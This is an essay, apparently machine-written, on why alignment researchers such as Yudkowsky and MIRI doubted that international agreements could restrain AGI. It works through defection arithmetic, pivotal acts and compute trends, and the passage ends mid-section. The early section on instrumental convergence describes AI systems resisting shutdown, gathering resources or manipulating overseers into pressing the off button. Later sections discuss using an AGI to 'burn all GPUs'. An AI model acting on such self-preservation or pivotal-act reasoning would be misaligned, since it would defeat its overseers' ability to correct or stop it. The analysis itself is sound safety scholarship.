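# Pessimism among alignment researchers about international coordination to restrain AGI development

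## Who the pessimists were and what they said could not be done

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Several companies are trying to build it, and since the early 2000s a small group of researchers has warned that it could kill everyone. Before 2023, many of them believed that states and companies could not agree in time to slow or stop the work. The belief was strongest at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, and its best-known advocate was MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky.

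The belief affected what people worked on, because those who think an agreement is impossible do not spend years asking for one. MIRI put its effort into technical research and into building a community that took the danger seriously, until it reversed itself in 2023 and began to campaign for an international halt. As of December 2026 no treaty forbids or caps the development of AGI, so the forecast has not failed in its plainest form. Whether it has failed in a weaker form depends on which of the pessimists' several forecasts one considers.

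### Why they expected AGI to be lethal

The pessimists expected no one to solve alignment, the technical problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend. They also expected an unaligned system to be deadly once it became a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023) trace this reasoning in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field.

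The pessimists' argument starts from what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Yudkowsky once believed instead that a greater mind would be a more moral one. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, writes in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) that this theory was why Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the organisation in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. Yudkowsky gave up the theory once he looked into the problem, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003.

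Very different goals also call for the same means. A system cannot make paperclips or cure cancer after somebody switches it off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to stay on, gather resources and keep people from altering the goal. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. An off switch does not easily solve the problem. Nate Soares, who led MIRI for years, and colleagues studied a system that assigns some value to having its shutdown button pressed. If the value is too low, the system resists shutdown, and if it is too high, the system has a reason to make its overseers press the button. If the designers tune the value so that the system is indifferent, it has a reason to take large risks and force a shutdown whenever things go less than very well.

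Yudkowsky added that engineers learn from failures, but they can safely fail only with AI systems too weak to be dangerous. He expected new problems to appear in more powerful systems, where a single failure would kill everyone.

Burden and colleagues note that much of this reasoning treats an AI as a machine for maximising a single quantity, which humans evidently are not, and that it is unclear whether an AGI would have to be one. Most AI researchers were also far less gloomy than those who expected death by default. In a 2017 talk, Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, described a survey in which AI researchers' median answer gave a 5% chance, still an alarming figure, to an extremely bad long-run outcome such as human extinction.

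Compute is the number of operations used to train or run an AI system. In the figures that Burden and colleagues reproduce, the compute behind leading systems doubled about every two years from 1960 to 2010, then every 5.7 months until around 2015, and roughly every 9.9 months after that. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a given capability needs, and it rises as methods improve. Because the world's supply of hardware was growing while the amount needed for any given capability was shrinking, the pessimists inferred that AGI would come within reach of more and more people.

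The pessimists also thought AGI was fairly close. In 2021 Soares put the odds of AGI by 2070 at around 85%. Bourgon reports that when MIRI polled most of its researchers in the autumn of 2023, their median guess was that AGI was nine years away. The mean was 14.6 years, with one outlier at 52.

### The people

MIRI's history explains some of the pessimism. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", so by 2021 the group most committed to a technical fix had lost faith in its own best attempt. Yet according to Bourgon, the difficulties of getting and enforcing an international agreement were so obvious that, until 2023, MIRI still had much more hope in some solution that went through alignment, even though alignment had progressed little.

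Some writers outside MIRI shared part of the view. One was Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog is popular among AI safety researchers. In a post released on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast as *Machine Alignment Monday 8/8/22* (2022), he compared AI safety to an imagined "fossil fuel community" in which people from oil companies and environmental activists went to the same parties. He set out the case for being less friendly to AI companies and pressing governments to regulate them, and noted that European rules on genetically modified organisms and American rules on nuclear power had effectively stopped those industries. He hesitated because he thought that a slowdown would fall mostly on the United States and the more careful companies, that coordinating the whole world looked extremely hard, and that the safety community would lose its friends inside the labs if it campaigned.

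In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AGI safety, arrived at extreme options: forcibly preventing anyone from making AGI, using friendly AGIs that no longer accept human correction to fight the bad ones, or building a massive defence system after a catastrophe. He thought it unlikely that anybody would carry them out.

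The people who disagreed before 2023 mostly knew the pessimists well. Dafoe was building a research group on AI politics at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Andrew Critch, a former MIRI researcher, reminded Yudkowsky in 2021 that pessimism about coordination can be self-fulfilling, since people who think cooperation is impossible won't attempt it. Yudkowsky published the warning alongside his own pessimistic remarks. Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, debated Yudkowsky at length that autumn, partly over how governments would behave. Paul Christiano, who had founded the Alignment Research Center, accepted much of what Yudkowsky said about the danger but objected to his certainty. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, made the fullest case that people had dismissed slowing AI development too quickly.

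Two MIRI staff members, Bourgon and Rob Bensinger, also took part in a 2018 meeting on AGI and the great powers at the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit. The resulting white paper, *Artificial General Intelligence*, by Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues, calls coordination a very hard problem and also a goal "that we can and should effectively work toward today". Bourgon and Bensinger's attendance does not show that they agreed with the paper, but the idea of working toward coordination was public five years before MIRI took it up.

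Yudkowsky had graded the policy options as early as 2001, with a minus sign for regulation, another for relinquishing the technology, and a plus for "selective support". The main statements after that run as follows:

- 2008: Yudkowsky, in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), writes that halting a technology tends to need unanimity, which he considers impossible to get.
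- 2013: Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy survey the proposed responses to AGI risk in a MIRI report, which a physics journal published the next year as *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2014). They doubt that political opinion would support a far-reaching surveillance network for the sake of AGI risk alone.
- 2017: Yudkowsky publishes a short book on civilizational inadequacy, the claim that institutions routinely fail at important tasks within their power. Dafoe gives his talk calling for work on global AI policy.
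- September 2021: Yudkowsky answers questions from invited researchers and calls the situation "incredibly grim".
- June 2022: Yudkowsky posts a long list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, in which he writes that joint restraint by the powerful actors would only postpone the deadline.
- December 2022: Grace, in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), replies to the whole family of objections.

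### Three claims that are easy to confuse

These statements mix three claims, and the differences matter for what would count as evidence.

- **Claim A:** no serious coordination will happen.
- **Claim B:** coordination may delay AGI but cannot stop it.
- **Claim C:** even the best plausible coordination is useless unless somebody solves alignment.

A treaty that capped the largest training runs would refute A, the claim that governments could not agree to restrain AGI development. It would not refute B, the claim that no such restraint would last, because B allows for treaties that are evaded or expire. Only a lasting halt would count against B, and the evidence would build up year by year. C is the claim that delay would do little good. Refuting it would take progress on alignment or evidence that extra time would help.

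Yudkowsky's own position was mostly B and C. In early September 2021 he took questions in an online chat where nearly all the other participants were anonymous. One asked whether the outlook was grim mainly for technical reasons or because people are hard to coordinate. Yudkowsky answered that the reasons were technical. He said everyone would still die even in a vastly better social situation, because a handful of cooperating projects could not stop someone else from building AGI three months or two years later. A handful of major governments could not stop it either, unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it. The questioner replied that this sounded like a coordination problem, with all of humanity as the party that fails to coordinate. Yudkowsky said he had not been considering a humanity with a telepathic hivemind. He had written fiction about a world that shut down progress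 in computing and made its powerful computers in one hidden base, but he said Earth was never going to do that. He concluded, "Relative to remotely plausible levels of future coordination, we have a technical problem."

The questioner seems to have had the stronger argument. "Technical" is the right answer only if one assumes the level of coordination Yudkowsky found plausible, which is the point in dispute. Someone who thought a thirty-year worldwide halt was achievable could accept everything he said about alignment and still call the problem political. His ranking of the obstacles is therefore not independent evidence that coordination must fail, because it already assumes that any coordination will be too weak or too brief.

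On claim A, that no serious coordination will happen, he was less pessimistic than his reputation suggests. He thought that at least some of the leading people at DeepMind and Anthropic would rather coordinate than destroy the world, and that their coordination would be worth having even if it gained only a year. He was more pessimistic about what would happen once the technology had spread further. He could picture national security officials telling their foreign counterparts that running stolen AGI code was as bad as a full nuclear launch, and leading groups agreeing not to race, but he was not sure that either could happen in real life. He added that none of this would save anyone without progress on alignment. When another participant suggested stirring up public fear of AGI research, he asked what the point of a delay of three months or two years would be if everyone died at the end.

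Dafoe had already sketched an answer to that question in 2017. He described a conjecture he found plausible, that alignment is not very hard if developers have time to test a finished system thoroughly, as regulators test a drug, and almost impossible if they do not. In that case the outcome depends on whether developers have the time and incentive to test, so preventing a race contributes directly to safety. A more recent essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, makes a similar case for "capability restraint". (Restraint, here and below, means not building, or delaying, AI systems that one could build, because they are dangerous.) The essay argues that safety work takes time at each stage of development, even if AI systems do most of it.

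Yudkowsky's objection is strong against a delay of a few months but much weaker against a delay of several decades, in which researchers might solve alignment or find another way to avoid the danger. Claim C therefore depends on claim B more than it first appears to, since delay looks useless largely because he expected it to be short.

MIRI's reversal in 2023 fits this reading. Bourgon explains that MIRI changed course because hope of a technical solution in time had declined further and the public and policymakers were more receptive than it had expected. MIRI's pessimism about alignment, which had once made delay look pointless, became its reason to ask for an enormous delay. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) refers to intergovernmental agreements to hold back frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, "for a very long time". Bourgon still described policy efforts as very unlikely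 to save humanity, but considered every other plan MIRI knew of even less likely to do so.

### A ladder of restraint

Since 2023 governments and companies have taken many actions that could count as coordination. The table sorts such actions into six steps, from the weakest commitment to the strongest, and shows the gap each one leaves.

| Step | What the parties do | What can still go ahead |
|---|---|---|
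| Talk | Leaders or officials meet and discuss the danger | Everything |
| Shared information | They tell one another about incidents, test results or planned systems | Everything, with better warning |
| Voluntary promise | A company or state undertakes to hold back under stated conditions | Anything, once the promiser changes its mind |
| National rule | A state puts limits into law for the developers it controls | Work in other countries |
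| Binding international limit | States bring into force a rule between them that forbids or caps some AI development | Work under the cap, and secret violations |
| Verified halt | States stop the development of more capable AI and can check that the others have stopped | Whatever the checks miss |

Claim A needs a threshold, since "serious" could mean almost anything. The fairest threshold is a binding international limit, because the pessimists were denying that states would constrain themselves, and a summit communiqué does not constrain them. Setting the threshold at a voluntary promise would make A much easier to refute, but few people believed that version of it.

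The lower steps still matter. Duettmann and colleagues recommended early cooperation on concrete, low-stakes issues because it creates precedents and machinery for later agreements. If they are right, a series of talks and promises should raise one's estimate of the chance of a treaty. The order of the steps is also only a rough guide to their effect, since a strict law in a country that held most of the world's AI chips could restrain more work than a treaty with a very high cap.

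Yudkowsky and Soares now call for the strictest level of restraint. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, on the companion website to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that governments would have to ensure that nobody used AI chips to develop more capable systems. How much other AI work could continue, including medical AI, would depend on how well governments could check compliance. In May 2026, Bourgon discussed an international agreement for a general audience in Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?*

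## Why one uncooperative developer was thought enough to defeat any agreement

Most agreements survive some cheating. A fishing treaty can still protect the fish if a few boats ignore it, because each boat takes only a small part of the stock. The pessimists thought AGI was different, because a single developer who went ahead could kill everyone, including those who had held back. An agreement would therefore have to restrain every capable developer for as long as the danger lasted, and the pessimists did not believe any agreement could do this.

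### Local, majoritarian and unanimous strategies

Yudkowsky (2008) sorted ways of reducing a risk by how many people have to cooperate. A local strategy needs one group with enough talent, money and determination to finish a particular task. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large body, such as a country's voters or the states in the United Nations, to behave in a certain way. A unanimous strategy needs everybody to cooperate, because one person or small group can wreck it by refusing.

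He considered unanimous strategies unworkable. He thought majoritarian strategies sometimes succeed if people have decades to build a movement, although history books mostly leave out the movements that failed. He usually found local strategies the most plausible. Raising a hundred million dollars is hard, but he thought it vastly easier than pushing through a global political change.

He thought the kind of strategy that could work for AI depended on what hostile and friendly AIs could do to one another. "Friendly AI" was his term at the time for an AI that reliably acts for the good of humanity. He described four cases.

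| What a hostile AI could do | What Friendly AIs could do | Who has to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| The first one could not cause a catastrophe | A majority of them could protect people from a few hostile ones | Most developers |
| The first one could not cause a catastrophe | Even one, with the help of human institutions, could fend off any number of hostile ones | One developer |
| The first to pass some threshold of intelligence could wipe out humanity | The first to pass that threshold could keep hostile AIs from arising or doing harm | One developer, who must also be the first |
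| Any one of them could destroy humanity despite the Friendly AIs | None could stop people from building one AI after another | Every developer, indefinitely |

Yudkowsky did not think people could choose among these cases. In his view, whether a lone defector could cause a global catastrophe depended on what kinds of AI are possible. He thought the case with a decisive first mover was the most likely, because he expected AI to improve in sharp jumps. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, traces this expectation to I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter. They would then find still more improvements and quickly far surpass human intelligence.

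He therefore planned for one team to build a Friendly AI before anyone else built an AI to a lower standard. If the sharp jumps never came, he expected he could switch to making most AIs friendly. In the last case in the table he thought humanity was doomed, since anyone who keeps dealing cards from a deck will eventually deal the ace of clubs. Building AIs that deliberately stay below a fixed level of ability would not help unless they could defeat the unlimited ones or prevent them from existing.

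This classification underlies Yudkowsky's claim that halting a technology tends to need an impossible unanimity. He wrote that merely slowing one down is a difficult majoritarian strategy. By his own account, then, a campaign to slow AI was the kind of project that sometimes succeeds, given decades. If AGI arrives when the median MIRI researcher expected in 2023, a movement that started in 2008 would have had about 24 years. Nobody could have known that in 2008, and Yudkowsky warned in the same chapter against relying on long advance notice.

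MIRI chose the local strategy. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem by itself and that he did not particularly expect this to change, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it".

### A more favourable view of regulation

Sotala and Yampolskiy accepted much of this reasoning in their survey but were more willing to try regulation. They agreed that any proposal needs a way to make nearly all AGIs safe or to keep the unsafe ones from doing considerable harm. They also agreed that regulation has to be global, because even one uncooperative country might lead to catastrophe.

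The first country to build AGI might gain an immense economic and military advantage, so restraint in some countries could encourage others to hurry. James Miller argued that most states would break a treaty because they could so easily work on AGI in secret, even though every state would be better off avoiding the race. Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt suggested that governments might act only after an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that made the possibility of AGI obvious to everyone, and that full AGI might then arrive before diplomats could finish negotiating.

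Sotala and Yampolskiy nonetheless supported regulation and listed it among the most promising medium-term approaches. They reasoned that states had successfully regulated many other technologies internationally, and that an AGI arms race seemed one of the worst possible outcomes. They considered Wilson's proposal the most detailed. It called for a treaty with a standing body of experts. Once the experts agreed that a line of research gave a "reasonable level of concern", states would have to regulate it or even temporarily prohibit it.

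The survey rejected relinquishment because nobody had ever given up a general, multi-use technology like AGI "for good". By that standard, a ban that lasted twenty years and then collapsed would count as a failure, even if researchers had used the time to make AGI safe. The survey mentions temporary bans, including Wilson's, but rejects relinquishment without considering how useful a temporary ban might be.

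### A deadline that moves

Yudkowsky returned to the argument in his June 2022 list. People cannot simply decide not to build AGI, he wrote, because GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI systems, are everywhere, and researchers keep improving their algorithms and publishing them. Two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do so as well. After that, weaker and weaker groups, with a smaller and smaller share of the world's computing power, will become able to build AGI. (How much compute AGI needs, and so how weak those groups could be, is a separate question.)

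Grace quotes Yudkowsky's argument that if all the powerful developers refuse together to build AGI, their refusal "just delays this time limit". He thought that removing the limit would require progress in computer hardware and software to stop completely worldwide. Grace also quotes another post, in which he imagined DeepMind and Anthropic backing off, only for Facebook AI Research to destroy the world perhaps a year later. He singled out Facebook's laboratory because its leaders openly scorned talk of AGI safety.

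*Why We Need Friendly AI* applies the same reasoning to a developer who builds a dangerous AI and keeps it safely locked up. That developer may only have delayed the danger, since other teams are probably not far behind and may be less cautious.

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly the danger could add up. Suppose N developers can build AGI, and each has the same probability q of breaking the agreement in any given year. Each developer then keeps the agreement for a year with probability 1−q, and if their decisions are independent, all N keep it for T years with probability (1−q)^(NT). The table assumes that q is 5%, that T is ten years, and that anyone who defects builds AGI unless somebody stops them.

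| Illustrative case | Chance that nobody builds AGI in ten years |
|---|---|
| Two developers | 36% |
| Five developers | 8% |
| Two developers at first, and one more each year | 4% |
| Five developers who always make the same choice | 60% |
| Five developers, with four out of five attempts stopped in time | 60% |

The pessimists were thinking of something like the 4% case, since they expected the number of capable developers to keep growing. An agreement among five independent developers would have a nine-in-ten chance of lasting ten years only if q were about 0.2%.

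The two 60% cases show that the argument depends heavily on unstated assumptions. Developers do not decide independently, because they read the same research, hear about the same accidents and often answer to the same government. If all five always made the same choice, the agreement would be no more likely to fail with five developers than with one. A defector also needs time to build AGI, during which the other parties can intervene. If they stopped four out of five attempts, the rate of successful defection would fall from 5% to 1% a year.

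Yudkowsky's argument is stronger over longer periods. Both 60% cases fall to about 22% after thirty years, and any constant risk of defection, however small, will eventually defeat an agreement. But the risk need not stay constant. Grace objects that his stories assume a world full of groups that are either trying to destroy it or badly mistaken about the danger. If developers came to believe that AGI would kill them too, q could fall close to zero, because hardly anyone would want to build it.

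### Pivotal acts

If no agreement can last, something else has to end the danger, and Yudkowsky thought it would have to be an AGI. In the 2022 list, he argued that building an AI that is safe because it is weak would accomplish nothing, since it would not stop another developer from soon building a stronger one that could destroy the world.

His alternative was a pivotal act, one large action that uses an aligned AGI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. The developers would have to do it while only one or a few groups had AGI. His usual example was to "burn all GPUs", using tiny machines that the AGI would design to seek them out. He did not recommend this, but offered it as a mild overestimate of the power a pivotal act would require. He chose it partly because he could truthfully deny advocating it. He thought every real candidate was outside the range of ideas that people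 would discuss seriously, and would remain so.

Others had already thought of using the first powerful AI to prevent the rest. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that Holden Karnofsky, who took part in the 2013 meeting with MIRI, suggested one way this could happen. The first team to build an AI that only answered questions and left decisions to people might use it to become powerful enough to prevent others from creating AGIs.

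Karnofsky hoped that such a system could be safe. Yudkowsky denied that any AI could be both weak enough to be safe and strong enough for a pivotal act. If the task were that easy, he reasoned, people could already do it without an AGI. They cannot, because their opponents are about as capable as they are and do not want to be stopped. Only an AI with abilities far beyond human ones could overcome that opposition, he argued, and any such AI would be dangerous unless aligned.

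Yudkowsky's case for pivotal acts holds only for someone who has already given up on agreement. Destroying the world's GPUs takes miraculous technology only if their owners and governments resist. If the main governments wanted the chips gone, police and customs officers could collect a great many of them. Weaker AI might also help people who had already agreed to cooperate. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite Carl Shulman's proposal to use machines as treaty inspectors that could report only violations, so that states could admit them without revealing other secrets. Such inspectors could not stop a determined opponent, but they might help preserve an agreement that would otherwise fail.

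Planning a pivotal act could also make agreement harder. Miller suggested that a country losing the race might launch a nuclear first strike because it believed a rival was close to AGI. A country would have even more reason to fear a rival that intended to use its AGI to disable everyone else's computers.

### What a temporary agreement is worth

Even if the pessimists are right that any agreement will fail sooner or later, it could still save everyone if researchers solve alignment first. In a second invented example, researchers have a constant chance of solving alignment, at a yearly rate s, and somebody defects at a constant yearly rate h. Whichever happens first decides the outcome. The chance that the solution comes first is then s/(s+h).

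If s is 3% and h is 20%, humanity's chance of survival is 13%. An agreement that halves h to 10% raises that chance to 23%, even though the agreement is still a poor one and either a solution or a defection arrives within eight years on average.

The chance depends only on the ratio of s to h, so doubling the rate of progress on alignment, from 3% to 6%, would also raise it from 13% to 23%. Anyone willing to spend a career making alignment research twice as fast therefore has the same reason to work on making defection half as likely, unless that is much harder. Grace complained that people in AI safety did not compare the two, and that they saw enormous political problems as a reason not to start, though they were enthusiastic about enormous efforts to solve enormous technical problems.

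She suspected that people habitually treat any force greater than zero as unlimited, so they count a halt that cannot last forever as no time at all and call a regulation worthless if it would miss one dangerous project. She admitted that this diagnosis might be unfair, and it is somewhat unfair to Yudkowsky. He wrote that restraint would delay the deadline, and he had already granted that even one extra year was worth having, but he doubted that the extra time would prevent the end.

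Grace gave several reasons to think a short delay might help. One year of delay gives the world eight billion extra person-years, and people need to use only a tiny part of them well. Relations between countries change often, and every year brings new chances for an agreement that was previously out of reach. Public opinion can also change within weeks, as it did in February 2020. A short delay could therefore lead to a longer one. She also doubted that the delay would be as short as Yudkowsky assumed, since regulation and public distaste often hold technologies back for much more than a year or two.

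Critch's warning that pessimism can be self-fulfilling also applies here, because q depends partly on what developers expect of each other. In the example with five independent developers, lowering q from 5% to 2.5% would raise the chance of ten years without a defection from 8% to 28%. But it is hard to say how much MIRI's pessimism influenced any developer's choices.

The pessimists' best reply is that s, the yearly chance of solving alignment, was close to zero because researchers were not on course to solve it. If s is only 0.1%, then halving h, the yearly chance that someone builds unaligned AGI, from 20% to 10% raises the chance of solving alignment in time from about 0.5% to 1%. Slowing development would then almost always delay the deaths by a few years rather than prevent them.

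Yudkowsky expected that people could solve alignment with a hundred years and unlimited attempts. He wrote that having a deadline would be a terrible challenge on its own, as would having only one attempt. An agreement to delay AGI would give researchers more time but not a second attempt. If the deadly problems appear only in systems too powerful to test safely, researchers might learn little during much of that extra time.

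Grace considered a related objection, that safety research may be more productive once there is more advanced AI to study. People who can slow AI by only a limited amount might then do better to wait before doing so. She found this plausible but knew of no decisive analysis. If the objection is right, it is a reason to slow AI later, and perhaps to prepare an agreement before anybody needs it.

Delay would also be valuable for reasons other than alignment research. In 2008 Yudkowsky discussed making humans more intelligent so that they could deal with AI. He had chosen to work on AI instead, mainly because he did not expect useful enhancement to arrive in time. A long delay would weaken that reason. Suppose that enhancement, or some other solution, had a 2% chance each year of ending the danger, while alignment research still had only a 0.1% chance. The chance of escape would then be about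 10% if h were 20%, and 17% if h were 10%.

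## How much computing power AGI needs and whether a small team could build it

The pessimists expected more and more groups to become able to build AGI, and whether that happens depends on how much compute AGI takes. If it takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, governments can find the builders, because a data centre of that size uses as much electricity as a town and needs parts that few companies sell. If it takes a good idea and a few ordinary computers, no government could find everyone who might be trying. Someone working at home could then build AGI even if every state kept an agreement not to.

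Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip that went on sale in 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations a second in training, and developers get perhaps 40% of that in practice. A training run of 10^26 operations, about the size of a large one in 2026, would take 8,000 H100s a year or 32,000 three months. Hiding 32,000 chips would be very hard, but sixteen fit into two servers, which a small company could buy for roughly half a million dollars.

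### AGI as a matter of insight

Moore's law predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling. Yudkowsky joked about a "Moore's law of mad science", quoted in Futurist Speaker's *Is Moore’s Law for Mad Science Inevitable?*, under which the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every eighteen months. On this view, cheap computing power lets people build an AI by brute force without understanding it. His 2008 chapter raised the same worry seriously, warning that hugely powerful computers might make AI easier to build but no easier to make safe.

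The early writing mostly treated AGI as an unsolved intellectual problem, though. The local strategy that Yudkowsky preferred makes most sense if talent is scarcer than hardware. *Why We Need Friendly AI* describes a "computing overhang", in which chips improve for years before anyone works out the algorithms for general intelligence. When somebody does, cheap and powerful machines are already plentiful, and copies of the AI could soon outnumber people. This would be about the worst case for regulators, since people would already own the necessary hardware and lack only the algorithms.

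How much hardware mattered was an open question when Yudkowsky (2013) asked, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, what an AI would gain by investing in more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. He proposed that each side of the debate state its expected returns precisely enough for historical evidence to refute them.

He was more definite about regulation. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, by the science journalist John Horgan, Yudkowsky imagined being able to decree laws himself. Unless he also had magical powers or an unshakeable regime, he could not see how any reasonable law would delay AI for very long "on a planet where computers are already ubiquitous".

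Soares still leaned towards insight over computing power in 2021. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had forecast the arrival of AGI by estimating when developers could afford an amount of computation derived partly from the human brain. Soares thought that such forecasts put AGI too late. He did not expect human-level intelligence to need human-level compute, and he saw a decent chance that new ideas would matter a great deal over fifty years. He had a point, since the brain is evidence that a certain amount of computation is enough, but a better design might need less.

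That September, Yudkowsky predicted that DeepMind would build AGI first and another developer would follow within a year. Two years after that, the technology would start to spread to Facebook's laboratory, to intelligence agencies stealing the code from one another, and to home hobbyists. By 2021, he no longer expected a small team to be first. Hobbyists come last in his forecast, and some of the people in it run stolen code, which takes far less compute than training a system from nothing. He could be right about the hobbyists even if small teams never had a chance of being first.

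### Gwern's case for regulating chip factories

The writer Gwern Branwen had already argued in 2012 that governments could slow progress in computer hardware. Gwern's essay, *Slowing Moore's Law*, dealt mainly with brain emulation, a proposed route to machine intelligence that copies a human brain in software. Emulation would take enormous computing power, which would require better chips and ever more advanced factories to make them. Each factory cost billions of dollars, and the price was rising so fast that few companies could still afford one. Gwern doubted that terrorists could do much to these factories but thought that states easily could, and concluded that global regulation of the factories could delay emulation.

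This is a good reply to the remark about ubiquitous computers, because although computers were everywhere in 2012, each new generation of chips came from a handful of plants. Regulating the plants would not remove the chips people already owned, so it could help only if AGI needed much more computing power than the world already had. That was a fair assumption for brain emulation. Anyone who expected a computing overhang could accept everything Gwern wrote about the plants and still deny that it applied to AGI.

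### What the leading models took

Deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, turned out to need a great deal of compute. OpenAI trained GPT-3 (2020) with about 3×10^23 operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4 (2023) at around 2×10^25, more than sixty times as much. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute budgets of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year.

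More recently, some of the best models have used less computing power than outsiders believed. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published some of the company's training data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new records.

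Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training costs from public information, pointed out that the word "most" leaves room for exceptions. He was replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Nesov thought that Anthropic's larger models had probably used more computing power, and guessed that the one it plans to start training in January 2027 will take about 1.5×10^27 operations, some 5,000 times as many as GPT-3.

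Only a few companies can pay for this much computing power. Most of the largest clusters belong to American technology firms, which either train models themselves or rent the machines to laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest patterns. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) guessed that AI chips took up about 15% of the world's chip-making capacity. That share can double fewer than three times before it reaches 100%, which is one reason Redwood Research expected the growth in training compute to slow by about 2029.

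Gwern was right about the factories, and events so far haven't supported the idea that a small team would build AGI first. No hobbyist or university group has trained a frontier model since 2020. As long as the leaders' computing budgets grow fourfold a year, a team with a fixed number of chips will see its share of the compute fall to a quarter of what it was the year before, even if it copies every new method at once. A different kind of AI could still change this, since the human brain runs on about 20 watts and so general intelligence doesn't physically require a data centre. But judging by the past six years, the first AGI will probably come from an organisation that any government could find.

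### How fast the requirement falls

The rest of the premise is that better methods later bring the same capability within reach of smaller groups. Researchers measure improvements in methods by their compute-equivalent gain. If a new method matches an old one's performance with a tenth of the operations, the gain is tenfold.

Gains in algorithmic efficiency have been large since researchers began measuring them. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Hernandez and Brown, found that by 2019 developers could match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012, with one forty-fourth of the training compute. The paper also stressed that gains from algorithms and hardware multiply. For example, a method that needs a third as many operations, run on chips that do twice as many operations for the same money, cuts the cost to a sixth.

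The usual estimate for language models is a threefold gain a year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fitted a statistical model to hundreds of past systems and estimated a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also gives threefold, which is near the top of its own range of tenfold every two to five years, or about 1.6-fold to 3.2-fold a year.

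More recent work points to faster progress. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined many tests of AI systems into a single scale of capability to compare models that had never been given the same test. They estimate progress of about sixfold a year. All these numbers are shaky, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold.

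Kaplan's disclosure fits the faster estimates, since it means Anthropic advanced the frontier without enormous training runs. Part of the improvement came after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. According to Radar Digital, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost identical pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Radar Digital attributes the gains to reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards good answers. That stage also uses compute, but backslashN cites a clarification from Anthropic that the 10^26 figure includes that compute.

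### The sum for sixteen chips

These rates give an estimate of when a small team could match a given model. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed perform about 2×10^23 operations in a year. A capability that takes 10^26 operations to train today needs 500 times as many. If the number of operations needed falls by a factor of g each year, the sixteen chips could do the training in a year after ln(500)/ln(g) years of progress. That is about 3.5 years at sixfold gains and 5.7 years at threefold gains, plus the year of training.

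The table repeats the calculation for other rates and for capabilities that cost less or more. The last column is there because nobody knows what AGI would cost, and it may well cost much more than today's models.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Costs 10^25 today | Costs 10^26 today | Costs 10^28 today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixfold (Ho and colleagues) | 2.2 years | 3.5 years | 6.0 years |
| Threefold, with chips also 1.3 times better value each year | 2.9 years | 4.6 years | 8.0 years |
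| Threefold | 3.6 years | 5.7 years | 9.8 years |
| 2.1-fold (Gundlach and colleagues) | 5.3 years | 8.4 years | 14.6 years |
| Tenfold every five years | 8.5 years | 13.5 years | 23.5 years |

The rate of progress matters more than the starting point. If the computing power required for a given capability falls sixfold each year, a capability that needs a hundred times as much takes the team only about two and a half years longer to reach. This is the strongest part of the pessimists' case, because even a very large requirement would not protect anyone for long if it kept shrinking that quickly.

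The second row uses a figure from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which puts the improvement in hardware performance per dollar at about 1.3-fold a year. The row applies only if the team can keep replacing its chips with better ones. An agreement that controlled sales of new chips would prevent that, but could do little to slow improvements in algorithms.

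### Whether small teams get the same gains

The calculation also assumes that a new method helps a small training run as much as a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this and found that it is often false.

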